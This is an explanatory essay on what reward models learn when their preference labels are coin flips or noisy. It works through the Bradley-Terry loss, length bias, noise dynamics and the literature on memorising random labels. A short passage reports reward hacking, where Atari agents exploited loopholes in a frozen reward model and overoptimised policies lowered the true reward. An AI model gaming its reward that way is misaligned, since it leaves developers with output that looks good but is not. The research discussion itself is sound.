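# What reward models learn when their preference labels carry no information

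## How does a reward model learn from preferences, and when do the labels say nothing?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Developers make one by further training a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, on comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. After training, the reward model takes the person's place and can score far more answers than anyone could read. Developers use the scores to pick good answers or to train another model to write them. The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, credit it with a central role in landmark models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT.

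The comparisons may contain nothing to learn, because annotators clicked at random, a bug scrambled the labels, or the two answers in each pair were equally good. Training still produces a reward model that scores every answer it receives, but it is not obvious what those scores reflect.

### Backbone, head and preference pairs

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, called the backbone. As the backbone processes a prompt and an answer, it computes an internal state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. According to Liu and colleagues, this list has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Normally, a final layer uses the state to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a much smaller one, the head, which multiplies each number in the state at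 the last token by a weight and adds up the results to get the score.

Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so the head starts at random values. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built their reward models this way in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and the scalar reward model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) still begins with a random head. A reward model therefore ranks answers before it is trained on any labels. The head's weights are arbitrary at that point, but the state they act on is not, because it comes from pretraining.

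Training then adjusts the head and backbone together, usually in a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the networks' size as about 350 million to 70 billion parameters. *RRC* (2026) notes that there are also generative reward models, which write their judgements as text, but the textbook treats the scalar kind as standard.

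The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks the answer the judge preferred as "chosen" and the other as "rejected".

### The loss on a single pair

The usual training loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each item a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strengths are exponentials of scores, this chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compares the model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

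The margin of a pair is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The model's predicted chance of the recorded label is σ(margin), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is minus the natural logarithm of that chance:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Suppose an annotator preferred answer A to answer B. The model might score A one point higher, score the two equally, or score A one point lower.

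| Margin | Predicted chance of the label | Loss | Strength of the push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The last column is the slope of the loss. Training raises the score of the response the label prefers relative to the other, and it has the strongest effect when the model ranks the pair opposite to the label.

A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, whichever answer the annotator chose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons improved very little on near-chance loss, whatever the size of the network.

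Since the loss contains only the margin, adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss. Researchers therefore set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Because both answers in a pair share a prompt, one could also add 5 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 3 from the score of every answer about tax law without changing the loss. Comparisons therefore train the order of answers to the same prompt, but not the order of answers to different prompts.

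Liu and colleagues point out more generally that, with a fixed backbone, training the head amounts to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, on the difference between the two answers' internal states. The data can therefore determine the head's weights only in directions in which those states differ. In other directions, the weights depend on their starting values and the training procedure.

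### Putting the scores to use

The simplest use of a reward model is Best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's project on answering questions using a web browser, the best of 64 answers won 68% of comparisons against single answers from the same model.

This selection also shifts the output away from what the language model would otherwise have written. Gao and colleagues quantify the shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For Best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 when N is 64. The formula does not depend on the reward model's quality, so as long as scores do not tie, a worthless reward model shifts the output as far as an excellent one, but towards different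 answers.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, now called the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, partly to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

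Errors in the score carry over to both methods. To measure the damage without paying for large numbers of human judgements, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model, then optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later declined.

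Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in Atari games when they froze a trained reward model and trained new agents to maximise it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the true game score plummeted. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter notion, overoptimisation, for the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. The looser definition is more useful for uninformative labels, because a proxy unrelated to quality might leave the true reward flat without ever lowering it.

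### Four situations that look alike

"Random", "noisy" and "uninformative" are loose words, and researchers apply them to labels that have quite different effects on training.

Preference labels assigned by coin flip carry no information about the answers, so even someone who knew everything about both answers could not predict the label better than chance. Each individual label still looks normal, and the loss pushes the margin towards the chosen answer as strongly as it would if someone had carefully compared the two.

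A tie is different because someone has compared the answers and found them equal. Ibarz and colleagues, whose annotators compared short clips of game play, recorded ties as half a vote for each side, and *RENEW* (2026) still describes labels of 0, 1 or 0.5. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets out a soft-label form of the Bradley-Terry loss, in which a label can be any probability p and the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible winners, weighted by p and 1 − p. When p is one half, as for a tie, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where it equals 0.693. A margin of 1 in either direction raises the loss to 0.81. A half-half label therefore pulls the two scores together, and in that sense it does carry information.

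In practice, the distinction between ties and coin flips is not always clear. Afsharrad and colleagues use a single label level both for answers that are about equal and for cases where the annotator is unsure, although equality and uncertainty are different. Aouad and colleagues break exact ties in gold reward at random, which turns each tie into a coin flip.

Labels can also be perfectly consistent but track something other than quality. In an extreme case, the answer with more commas would always win. A reward model could learn that rule and predict new labels almost without error, so the labels would carry plenty of information, but none about what the developer cares about. Real datasets can have milder versions of this problem. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three datasets, and in two of them no annotator compared answers for quality. The labels in Stack,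 a set of technical questions, came from upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, a set of dialogues, the labels came from the instructions used to generate each answer. The model wrote some answers under a prompt with "generate unhelpful outputs" added, and those were labelled as rejected. Neither upvotes nor instructions are judgements of quality, though both presumably have a good deal to do with it.

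Weak labels are mostly noise with a slight lean towards the better answer. Aouad and colleagues model them by dividing the difference in gold reward by a noise scale, β, before applying the sigmoid. With β at 1, an answer that is better by one unit is preferred 73% of the time. With β at 10, it is preferred 52.5% of the time. As β grows without limit, the labels approach coin flips, which carry no information about quality however many are collected. For any finite β, more comparisons can make up for some of the noise. In their idealised setting, where the true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, the achievable gain grows with the number of comparisons at the same rate for noisy labels as for clean ones, and noise changes only the constant factor. This result assumes the best possible use of the data, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular network will achieve that rate.

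### Two ways of counting noise

Experimenters sometimes replace a share of the labels with random ones and sometimes reverse a share of them. A random replacement agrees with the original label half the time, so replacing 20% of labels at random reverses only 10%. The share of reversed labels is called the swap rate. Replacing every label with a coin flip therefore gives a swap rate of 50%.

Ibarz and colleagues used this conversion in their loss. They assumed that annotators answered at random 10% of the time, so they changed the predicted chance P to 0.9P + 0.05, which corresponds to a swap rate of 5%. For a general swap rate s, P becomes (1 − 2s)P + s. At s = 0.5, the first term vanishes and every pair has a predicted chance of one half, whatever the answers. Above 50%, the labels carry information again, but in reverse, and a dataset with all its labels reversed holds exactly as much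 information as the original.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements, at swap rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. Swapping 30% of the labels is equivalent to randomising 60% of them. Wu puts the share of labels that were already wrong before swapping at 10 to 15%. Some swaps correct a wrong label, so if 15% are wrong at the outset, swapping 10% leaves 22% wrong rather than 25%. At a swap rate of 50%, half the labels are wrong whatever the starting error rate.

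### What accuracy at chance leaves open

The standard test of a reward model is pair accuracy, the share of held-out pairs (those not used in training) in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Singhal and colleagues report 61.5% for a reward model trained on human judgements from the WebGPT project, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Pair accuracy measures agreement with the labels, whatever their source, and the highest figure is for RLCD, whose labels came from prompt instructions. Pair accuracy also needs to be compared with what simple rules achieve. Always choosing the longer answer gives 55.7% on the WebGPT data, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

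Length correlation can be computed without labels. Singhal and colleagues took sets of eight answers to the same prompt, computed the correlation between length and score within each set, and averaged the results. Random scores would give 0 and a perfect straight-line relation would give 1. The averages for their standard reward models were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three datasets. Wu computed the correlation over all 17,104 test answers together, so the result also reflects score differences between prompts, which the training loss does not constrain.

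A reward model trained on coin flips should have a pair accuracy of about 50%, but its scores can still rank answers consistently. If the held-out labels are also coin flips, every model gets about 50%, including a perfect judge of quality. If the held-out labels are sound, 50% shows that the scores do not track what those labels track. For example, a model that always scored the longer answer higher would get exactly 50% on a test set in which longer answers won half the time. Wu reports a case of this sort, in which accuracy fell to chance at a swap rate of 50% while the scores still followed length. A default ordering is one that the labels did not determine. What does determine it, and is it the same from one model to the next?

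## What does the training objective ask for when the labels are coin flips?

With unlimited coin-flip labels, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model gives every answer to a prompt the same score. A finite set of labels also contains chance patterns, which the model fits. Early in training, it mostly fits patterns in whatever varies most between answers, which may well be length.

### Endless coin flips

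When the model scores answer A one point above answer B, a coin-flip label favors A half the time, and the loss pushes A's lead up with strength 0.27. The other half of the time, the label favors B, and the loss pushes the lead down with strength 0.73. The average push is downward, with strength 0.23. The two pushes cancel only when the lead is zero.

If the first answer in a pair wins with probability p, the average loss is lowest when its score exceeds the second answer's by log(p/(1 − p)). For coin-flip labels, p is one half, so the best difference is zero. A model can achieve this for every pair by giving all answers to a prompt the same score. Enough training on fresh coin flips should therefore erase any ordering the model began with, even one that tracked quality.

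Wu's results partly fit this. At a swap rate of 50%, the margins on test pairs were distributed symmetrically around zero. Any ordering unrelated to the test labels would also produce that symmetry, but the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell too, from 39.0% with unswapped labels to effectively zero, and confident mistakes did not increase. Wu concludes that the model lost confidence overall. Since a newly initialized reward head may also produce small margins, the result shows only that training did not build a strong ordering, not that it erased one.

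The exception is a feature that never differs within a training pair, since its weight keeps its starting value. If every training pair consisted of two English answers, a later comparison between an English and a French answer would still depend on the starting weight for "written in French". In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) call the set of such directions a frozen subspace. A penalty on large weights removes the exception. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show that with a linear head, a frozen backbone and a fixed quadratic penalty, the loss has a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches from any start. For coin flips, every weight is zero at that point. They caution that their optimiser, AdamW, does not minimise that fixed objective.

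Published guarantees for deep reward models don't determine how a model ranks answers before the flattening is complete. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) bounds the error in the predicted preference probabilities when the true reward is a smooth function of the answer's features. The reward behind coin flips is constant, and therefore perfectly smooth, so the theorem seems compatible with a flat optimum. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds regret, the reward lost by picking the model's favourite answer instead of the best one. The bound is tighter when the best answer's chance of winning stays well away from one half, which is never the case with coin flips. But the paper defines regret by the reward behind the labels, and when that reward is constant,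 every choice has zero regret. A bound on regret therefore cannot distinguish a model that prefers long answers from one that prefers short ones.

### A finite set of coin flips

A real dataset has a limited number of pairs, n. Suppose the backbone stays frozen, so each answer has fixed features and training reduces to the logistic regression described earlier. Sun and colleagues trace this form to work by Springall in 1973.

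Features usually overlap, since longer answers may also contain more lists. Principal directions make the calculation easier. They are combinations of features whose differences are uncorrelated across pairs. For one such direction, let

- d be the first answer's value minus the second answer's value;
- λ be the variance of d across pairs (d averages zero because the order of the two answers is arbitrary);
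- w be the head's weight on the direction;
- y be the label, +1 if the first answer wins the coin flip and −1 if the second does.

Let m be the first answer's score minus the second's. As long as m is small, one label pushes on it with a strength close to y/2 − m/4. The first part comes from the coin flip, and the second pulls the scores back together. Multiplying the push by d and averaging over all pairs gives the rate at which the weight changes:

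dw/dt = b/2 − λw/4

Here b is the average of y × d over the n pairs, and t is training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The equation describes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps on all the pairs at once. Each principal direction follows its own copy of the equation, and the solution is

w(t) = w(0) e^(−λt/4) + (2b/λ)(1 − e^(−λt/4))

The first term is the starting weight, fading away. The second is the noise that the model has fitted. If the coin flips balanced perfectly, b would be zero, but in a finite sample it varies around zero with variance λ/n. To find the effect on new pairs, one squares the noise term, averages it over possible sets of labels and multiplies by λ, since a weight matters more where answers differ more. The direction then adds this much variance to the score differences on new pairs:

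(4/n)(1 − e^(−λt/4))²

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) derives a noise term of the same form for ordinary least squares. Advani and Saxe found the same pattern in linear networks, where the effect of the starting weights fades and the noise grows. The version for preference labels is a hand calculation rather than a published theorem, and it relies on the Bradley-Terry loss behaving like squared error when scores are small.

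To illustrate how training time matters with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and "length" and "subtle quality" are two principal directions with variances of 4 and 0.25.

| Training time t | Starting length weight left | Starting quality weight left | Noise variance from length | Noise variance from quality | Ratio of noise variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 94% | 0.0016 | 0.000015 | 109 |
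| 10 | under 0.01% | 54% | 0.0040 | 0.00086 | 4.6 |
| 100 | about 0% | 0.2% | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 1.0 |

The ratio of the fitted noise in length to that in the other direction starts at 256, the square of the ratio between their variances. At t = 1, nearly all the fitted noise is still in length. By t = 100, the two directions contribute equally, because both contributions approach 4/n, which does not depend on λ. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a related sequence for random feature regression, in which directions with high variance dominate at first, slow ones matter more later, and the variance from noise builds up over time.

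The effect on the scores is small. A noise variance of 0.004 means a typical score difference of 0.063, which gives the higher-scoring answer a 51.6% predicted chance of being preferred. Chance alone produces a similar imbalance in 1,000 coin flips. The longer answer's number of wins has a standard deviation of about 16, so its win rate typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points.

A real head has many more than two directions. If 100 directions contributed equally, the correlation between score differences and length differences would typically have a magnitude of about 0.1. A much stronger correlation within prompts would suggest that training stopped early, or that something not included in this linear picture affected the scores.

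Developers usually train reward models in a single pass, which changes what happens late in training. Advani and Saxe point out that a network can't overtrain in the usual sense if it sees each example only once, but each new coin flip still moves the weights. For plain stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η and batches of B pairs, a similar hand calculation gives a noise variance of (ηλ/2B)(1 − e^(−λt/2)) in each direction. At a constant learning rate, the noise never becomes equal across directions. In the example, the ratio of the noise variance in length to that in quality starts at 256 and settles at 16, so the noise stays concentrated in length.

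### A predictable axis with an unpredictable sign

The quantity b is as likely to be negative as positive, even when scores are not small. This is because reversing every label in a set of coin flips gives an equally likely set, and a head that starts at zero and trains on the reversed labels ends up with exactly the opposite scores. We can therefore predict that length will matter early in training, but not whether the model will prefer long or short answers.

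The same argument covers a network whose backbone trains along with the head, if the head's random starting weights are equally likely to have either sign. Reversing the labels and the signs of all the head's starting weights leaves the loss unchanged at every step, so the backbone trains exactly as before while every score changes sign. Across many random heads and sets of coin flips, a preference for longer answers should therefore be exactly as common as a preference for shorter ones. This too is a deduction from the loss rather than a published result.

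Three independent runs would agree on the sign of the length correlation by chance one time in four, and five runs one time in 16. Agreement more often than that would need an explanation. So would an average correlation clearly different from zero, such as the positive one Wu reports at a swap rate of 50%. The sign can vary even when the labels are informative, since Li and colleagues found opposite signs for length at two model sizes.

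Starting weights could break the symmetry if several runs share the same random head, or if the head comes from a pretrained model. But in the linear calculation, their influence fades fastest in the directions with the highest variance. In the example, 94% of the starting weight on quality remains at t = 1 but only 37% of the weight on length, so an inherited preference about length would be among the first to fade.

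Changes in the backbone are harder to predict. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) shows that, with squared error, fresh label noise can move a network's parameters steadily along a particular path, even though the noise averages to zero. By the symmetry argument, this drift can't create an average preference for long answers across random heads. It might strengthen a preference already present in a head that wasn't randomly initialized.

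The labels are another possible cause. Runs with different random seeds but the same scrambled labels share the same accidental imbalance, so they would tend to agree on the sign. Wu trained five DeBERTa models and three Gemma models at each swap rate, but does not state whether each seed had its own random swaps.

Finally, the scrambling may be incomplete. A swap rate of 49% leaves 2% of the original signal, which can exceed the noise in a large dataset. With 160,800 pairs, the size of Wu's training set, the fitted noise in one direction is typically 0.005 at convergence. If clean labels would have led to length-related score differences of 0.3, the remaining signal would be 0.006, which is larger than the noise. Wu swapped a random half of the pairs, which should leave none of the original signal on average.

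### Half-half labels

The model fits noise because each coin flip marks one answer as the winner. A half-half label gives the same average push without the noise. When two answers have equal scores, a half-half label leaves the scores alone, whereas a coin flip pushes them apart with strength 0.5 in a random direction. Under half-half labels, a head that starts at zero stays there, and any other head loses its starting weights, beginning with the directions of highest variance. Collecting k independent coin flips for each pair gives an intermediate result because it divides the noise variance by k.

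A developer can also discard pairs with no clear winner. Ibarz and colleagues kept ties as half-half labels but discarded pairs of clips that an annotator said could not be compared. When a pair is discarded, the rest of the data determines the difference between its scores, whereas a half-half label pushes the scores together. That push is useful when the answers differ greatly in length but not in quality, because it penalizes any weight the model puts on length.

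### Weak signal under uniform noise

Real labels usually contain some signal. If the swap rate e is the same for every pair, a true chance P that the first answer wins becomes (1 − 2e)P + e. For a small true score difference m, P is about 1/2 + m/4, so the chance after swapping is about 1/2 + (1 − 2e)m/4. The labels therefore look as if the true difference were about (1 − 2e)m.

Every true coefficient shrinks by this same factor, whether it belongs to length or to subtle quality. A swap rate of 30% leaves 40% of each, and a swap rate of 45% leaves 10%. Uniform noise alone therefore doesn't increase length's share of the signal. Large differences shrink proportionally more than small ones. At a swap rate of 30%, a true difference of 0.5 becomes 0.20, a true difference of 3 becomes 0.76, and no learned difference can exceed 0.85.

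The error rate may also depend on whether the first or second answer is better. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a separate rate for each case, and when the rates are equal, its formula gives the same factor of 1 − 2e. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that randomly exchanging the two answers makes unequal rates equal. For example, error rates of 10% when the first answer is better and 30% when the second is better would act like a uniform 20%.

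Length's share of the signal would grow if the noise fell more heavily on pairs in which subtle quality decides the winner. If 10% of labels were swapped where length decides and 40% where quality decides, length would keep 80% of its signal and quality only 20%. Such uneven noise seems plausible for human annotators, who can see at a glance which answer is longer. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses a related kind of noise, in which labels are less reliable for examples close to the boundary between preferred and rejected. The result applies to length only if pairs that differ mainly in quality tend to lie near that boundary.

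Stopping early also increases length's share, because the model learns high-variance directions first. At t = 1 in the example, it has learned 63% of the length signal and 6% of the quality signal. These percentages are the same at every swap rate, so label noise increases length's share in this way only if developers stop sooner when labels are noisier. They have some reason to do so. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that, for a certain class of datasets, a network close to its starting point fits the correct labels while essentially ignoring the corrupted ones.

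More data helps against uniform noise. In the linear calculation, the signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the typical size of the fitted noise falls as one over the square root of n. At a swap rate of 30%, a developer would need 6.25 times as many pairs to restore the original signal-to-noise ratio. Aouad and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry noise described earlier, which falls more heavily on close pairs and changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels. The reward models still followed the predicted scaling trend, though slightly less closely than with clean labels, and they suggest that more comparisons would average out the noise.

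### Where the linear picture fails

The small-score approximation can fail even with a frozen backbone, if the head has too many features for the number of pairs. Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, studied logistic regression on coin-flip labels with normally distributed features. If there are fewer than half as many features as labels, the best-fitting weights are finite. With more features than that, some combination almost certainly predicts every coin flip correctly, and the loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the threshold would be 8,192 pairs. According to *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020), the threshold does not depend on the details of how the features vary together, so a large variance in length would not change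 it.

Full fine-tuning poses a different difficulty because the network's features change during training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) examines when one can ignore this change. It represents each text by the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its parameters. If those gradients hardly change, the network behaves like a linear model with the gradients as its features, and the calculation for a frozen backbone still applies, with different values of λ.

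Their theory, however, assumes that a very wide pretrained network already solves the task, so the loss gradient is small. They note that a randomly initialised head cannot satisfy this assumption. Coin-flip labels violate it with any head, because when the margin is zero, each label still gives a gradient of magnitude 0.5 with respect to the margin. The network might still behave linearly, but their proof does not cover this case.

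The early noise also depends on the optimiser. Malladi and colleagues show that early steps of Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, depend on the signs of the gradients and hardly on their sizes. If length and quality each had a single weight of their own, the early noise variance would be proportional to λ instead of λ². In the example, the variance would still be larger for length than for quality, but by a factor of about 16 instead of 256.

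A network's features can also change while its loss barely does. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) analyzes a network with m hidden units as it trains on pure noise. At first, the weights hardly move. Over times of order √m, they move substantially, but the training error stays almost the same. The network fits the noise only over times of order m. If large reward models behave similarly, a model could develop new features while its loss stayed near 0.693.

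One of Wu's experiments seems to conflict with the linear calculation. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, either in the pairs with the highest margins or in those with the lowest. Reversing the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the high-margin pairs left it largely intact. In the linear calculation, pairs with large differences contribute most to the average push, so reversing them should have done more damage.

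Models with fixed features and deep networks also behave differently in experiments with images. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained classifiers on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with fixed random labels. With fixed features or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the model memorised the car labels. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy only after they had memorised all the car labels. An exactly solvable model with fixed features can reproduce either pattern, depending on the balance between the part that learns a shared rule and the part that stores individual labels. In one setting of this model, training to the end is best when random labels make up less than about 26% of the data, and stopping early is better above that level. How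 deep networks learn features with a favourable balance remains an open question.

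## What do neural networks in general learn from random labels?

Most experiments on random labels use image classifiers. With enough passes over the data, these networks can memorise completely random labels, though they usually learn patterns shared by many pictures first. Training on random labels also leaves some information about the pictures in the early layers. Pretrained language models memorise noisy labels later and keep much of what they learned in pretraining, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from data in which at least half the labels were correct.

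### Memorising pure noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training picture a random label to see whether training would fail. They used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and kept the usual training settings. A small version of Google's Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters, reproduced 100% of the random labels. It chose the true category for 9.8% of new pictures, about the same as guessing. When trained on true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but it got 85.8% of new pictures right. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels.

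These networks can memorise their whole training set, so limited size can't explain why they generalise from true labels. One standard bound on the error on new data uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a type of model can fit random labels, and this bound becomes uninformative when the fit is perfect.

As with pair accuracy, a result at chance leaves open whether the network sorts new pictures by some feature unrelated to category.

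### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised 20 to 80% of the labels in CIFAR10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on correctly labelled new pictures peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they memorised the random ones. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures this in simple networks. After five passes over the data, the networks predicted the true label for 96% of the corrupted examples when 20% of labels were corrupted, and for 83% when 80% were corrupted. They had memorised at most 3% of the corrupted labels by then, and 96 to 98% after 200 passes.

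The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes the delay in fitting random labels to conflicting weight updates, which largely cancel out early in training. Correct labels for similar examples push the weights in the same direction.

This explanation requires the errors to be inconsistent, but human errors are often consistent. *NoiseBench* (2024) tested language models on finding names in text and found that they memorised real labelling errors immediately but memorised simulated random errors only later, presumably because real errors follow patterns. Whether networks fit correct or wrong labels first can also depend on the training method. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels first when every training step used the whole dataset.

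If all the labels are random, the only patterns left to learn are accidental ones. Arpit and colleagues found some evidence that networks learn them. They trained 100 networks for a single pass on the same data, with different starting weights and orderings, and counted how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. When the inputs were random noise, the error rates varied between examples no more than expected by chance. When the inputs were real pictures with random labels, some examples were consistently easier than others, which they took as a sign that the networks used shared patterns. This is the image experiment most similar to training a reward model for a single pass on coin-flip labels.

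### Why first-layer weights line up with the data

Each unit in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its weights define a direction in input space. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) proves that training on random labels aligns these directions with the principal directions of the data.

The proof relies on symmetry. It assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero, with more spread in some principal directions than in others, and that the starting weights favour no direction. Reflecting all the inputs along one principal direction, which flips the sign of every value in that direction, gives inputs exactly as likely as the originals. Random labels are equally likely to accompany either version, whereas reflecting a picture could change its true category. Gradient descent on the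 reflected inputs, from reflected starting weights, ends at the reflection of the original result.

The trained weights must therefore have the same distribution before and after the reflection. This means that they average zero in every principal direction and that weights in different principal directions are uncorrelated, so the weights vary along the same principal directions as the data. The sign of the weights along each direction can't be predicted, just as one can't predict whether a reward model trained on coin flips will prefer longer or shorter responses.

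The proof doesn't determine how large the weights become in each direction. In experiments, Maennel and colleagues found that weight size first rose and then fell as the spread of the data along a direction increased. They suggest that the network learns faster in directions with more spread, but that training limits the weights in the directions with the most spread, which keeps those directions from dominating the rest. The linear calculation for a reward head gives a similar rise and fall, because the variance of the fitted weight is about λt²/4n in directions learned slowly and 4/λn in directions learned quickly.

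### Useful early layers and damaged later ones

To test whether such weights are useful, Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a widely used image network, on 20,000 CIFAR10 pictures randomly assigned to five categories. They then retrained it on 25,000 different pictures, and it learned faster than a network trained from scratch, both with true labels and with new random ones. They had rescaled the weights to their original size, so the speed-up did not come merely from larger weights. However, the retrained network's final accuracy on new pictures was lower.

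They also showed that the benefit didn't depend on the labels, by computing starting weights for up to three layers of a small network from the principal directions of the pictures alone.

| Layers with computed starting weights | Test accuracy after 100 steps | Test accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| 1 | 33% | 55% |
| 2 | 37% | 56% |
| 3 | 40% | 56% |

With all three layers computed this way, the network did as well as one that inherited three layers trained on random labels. The random-label training therefore helped by capturing information about the pictures, which was available without labels.

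Later layers can cancel this benefit. When Maennel and colleagues used 50 random categories and slightly larger starting weights, the first round of training slowed the second. Units in the later layers had specialised so much that each responded to only a few pictures, and many stopped responding on the new task. These units output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero for every picture receives no gradient and cannot recover. Making the layer wider reduced the damage.

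Maennel and colleagues found, across 3,120 trained models, that training on random labels usually sped up later learning and rarely slowed it. The evidence is weaker for ImageNet. In the smaller of two sets of ImageNet experiments, only one type of network benefited, the one whose weights they had not rescaled.

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, measured the damage more directly. They set aside a network's last layers and classified each new picture by the true categories of the 20 training pictures with the most similar internal states. For a network called ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the results were:

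| Training | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels, with altered copies | 76.2% |
| True labels | 83.6% |
| True labels, with altered copies | 91.3% |

Memorising random labels left the internal states less useful than those of an untrained network. The earliest layer's score fell only slightly, from 36.9% to 34.3%.

The result reversed when the network saw each picture in constantly changing versions that were cropped, flipped, recoloured or blended with another picture. There were too many versions to memorise separately, so the network had to learn what they had in common, according to Anagnostidis and colleagues. It memorised the random labels only in its last layers. Giving related pictures the same random label was not enough. Accuracy was only 12.4% when the researchers replaced the altered copies with different pictures of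 the same true category. Preference datasets don't normally contain many altered copies of each answer, so reward models probably don't get this benefit.

### Pretrained language models

Pretraining delays memorisation. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained Google's BERT to find names in text after scrambling up to half the labels. BERT learned the general patterns within the first few passes through the data. Its performance then levelled off for several passes, during which it gave the mislabelled words their correct labels. It memorised the errors only after that. When training stopped during the plateau, 30% noise lowered validation performance by only 0.9%. A BERT with random starting weights had no such plateau.

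A network can memorise a wrong answer and still be able to compute the right one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. The models first learned to give the correct sum even for the mislabelled additions, and later memorised the wrong answers. After that, reading out a middle layer still gave the first digit of the correct sum about half the time, while the final layer almost always gave the memorised digit.

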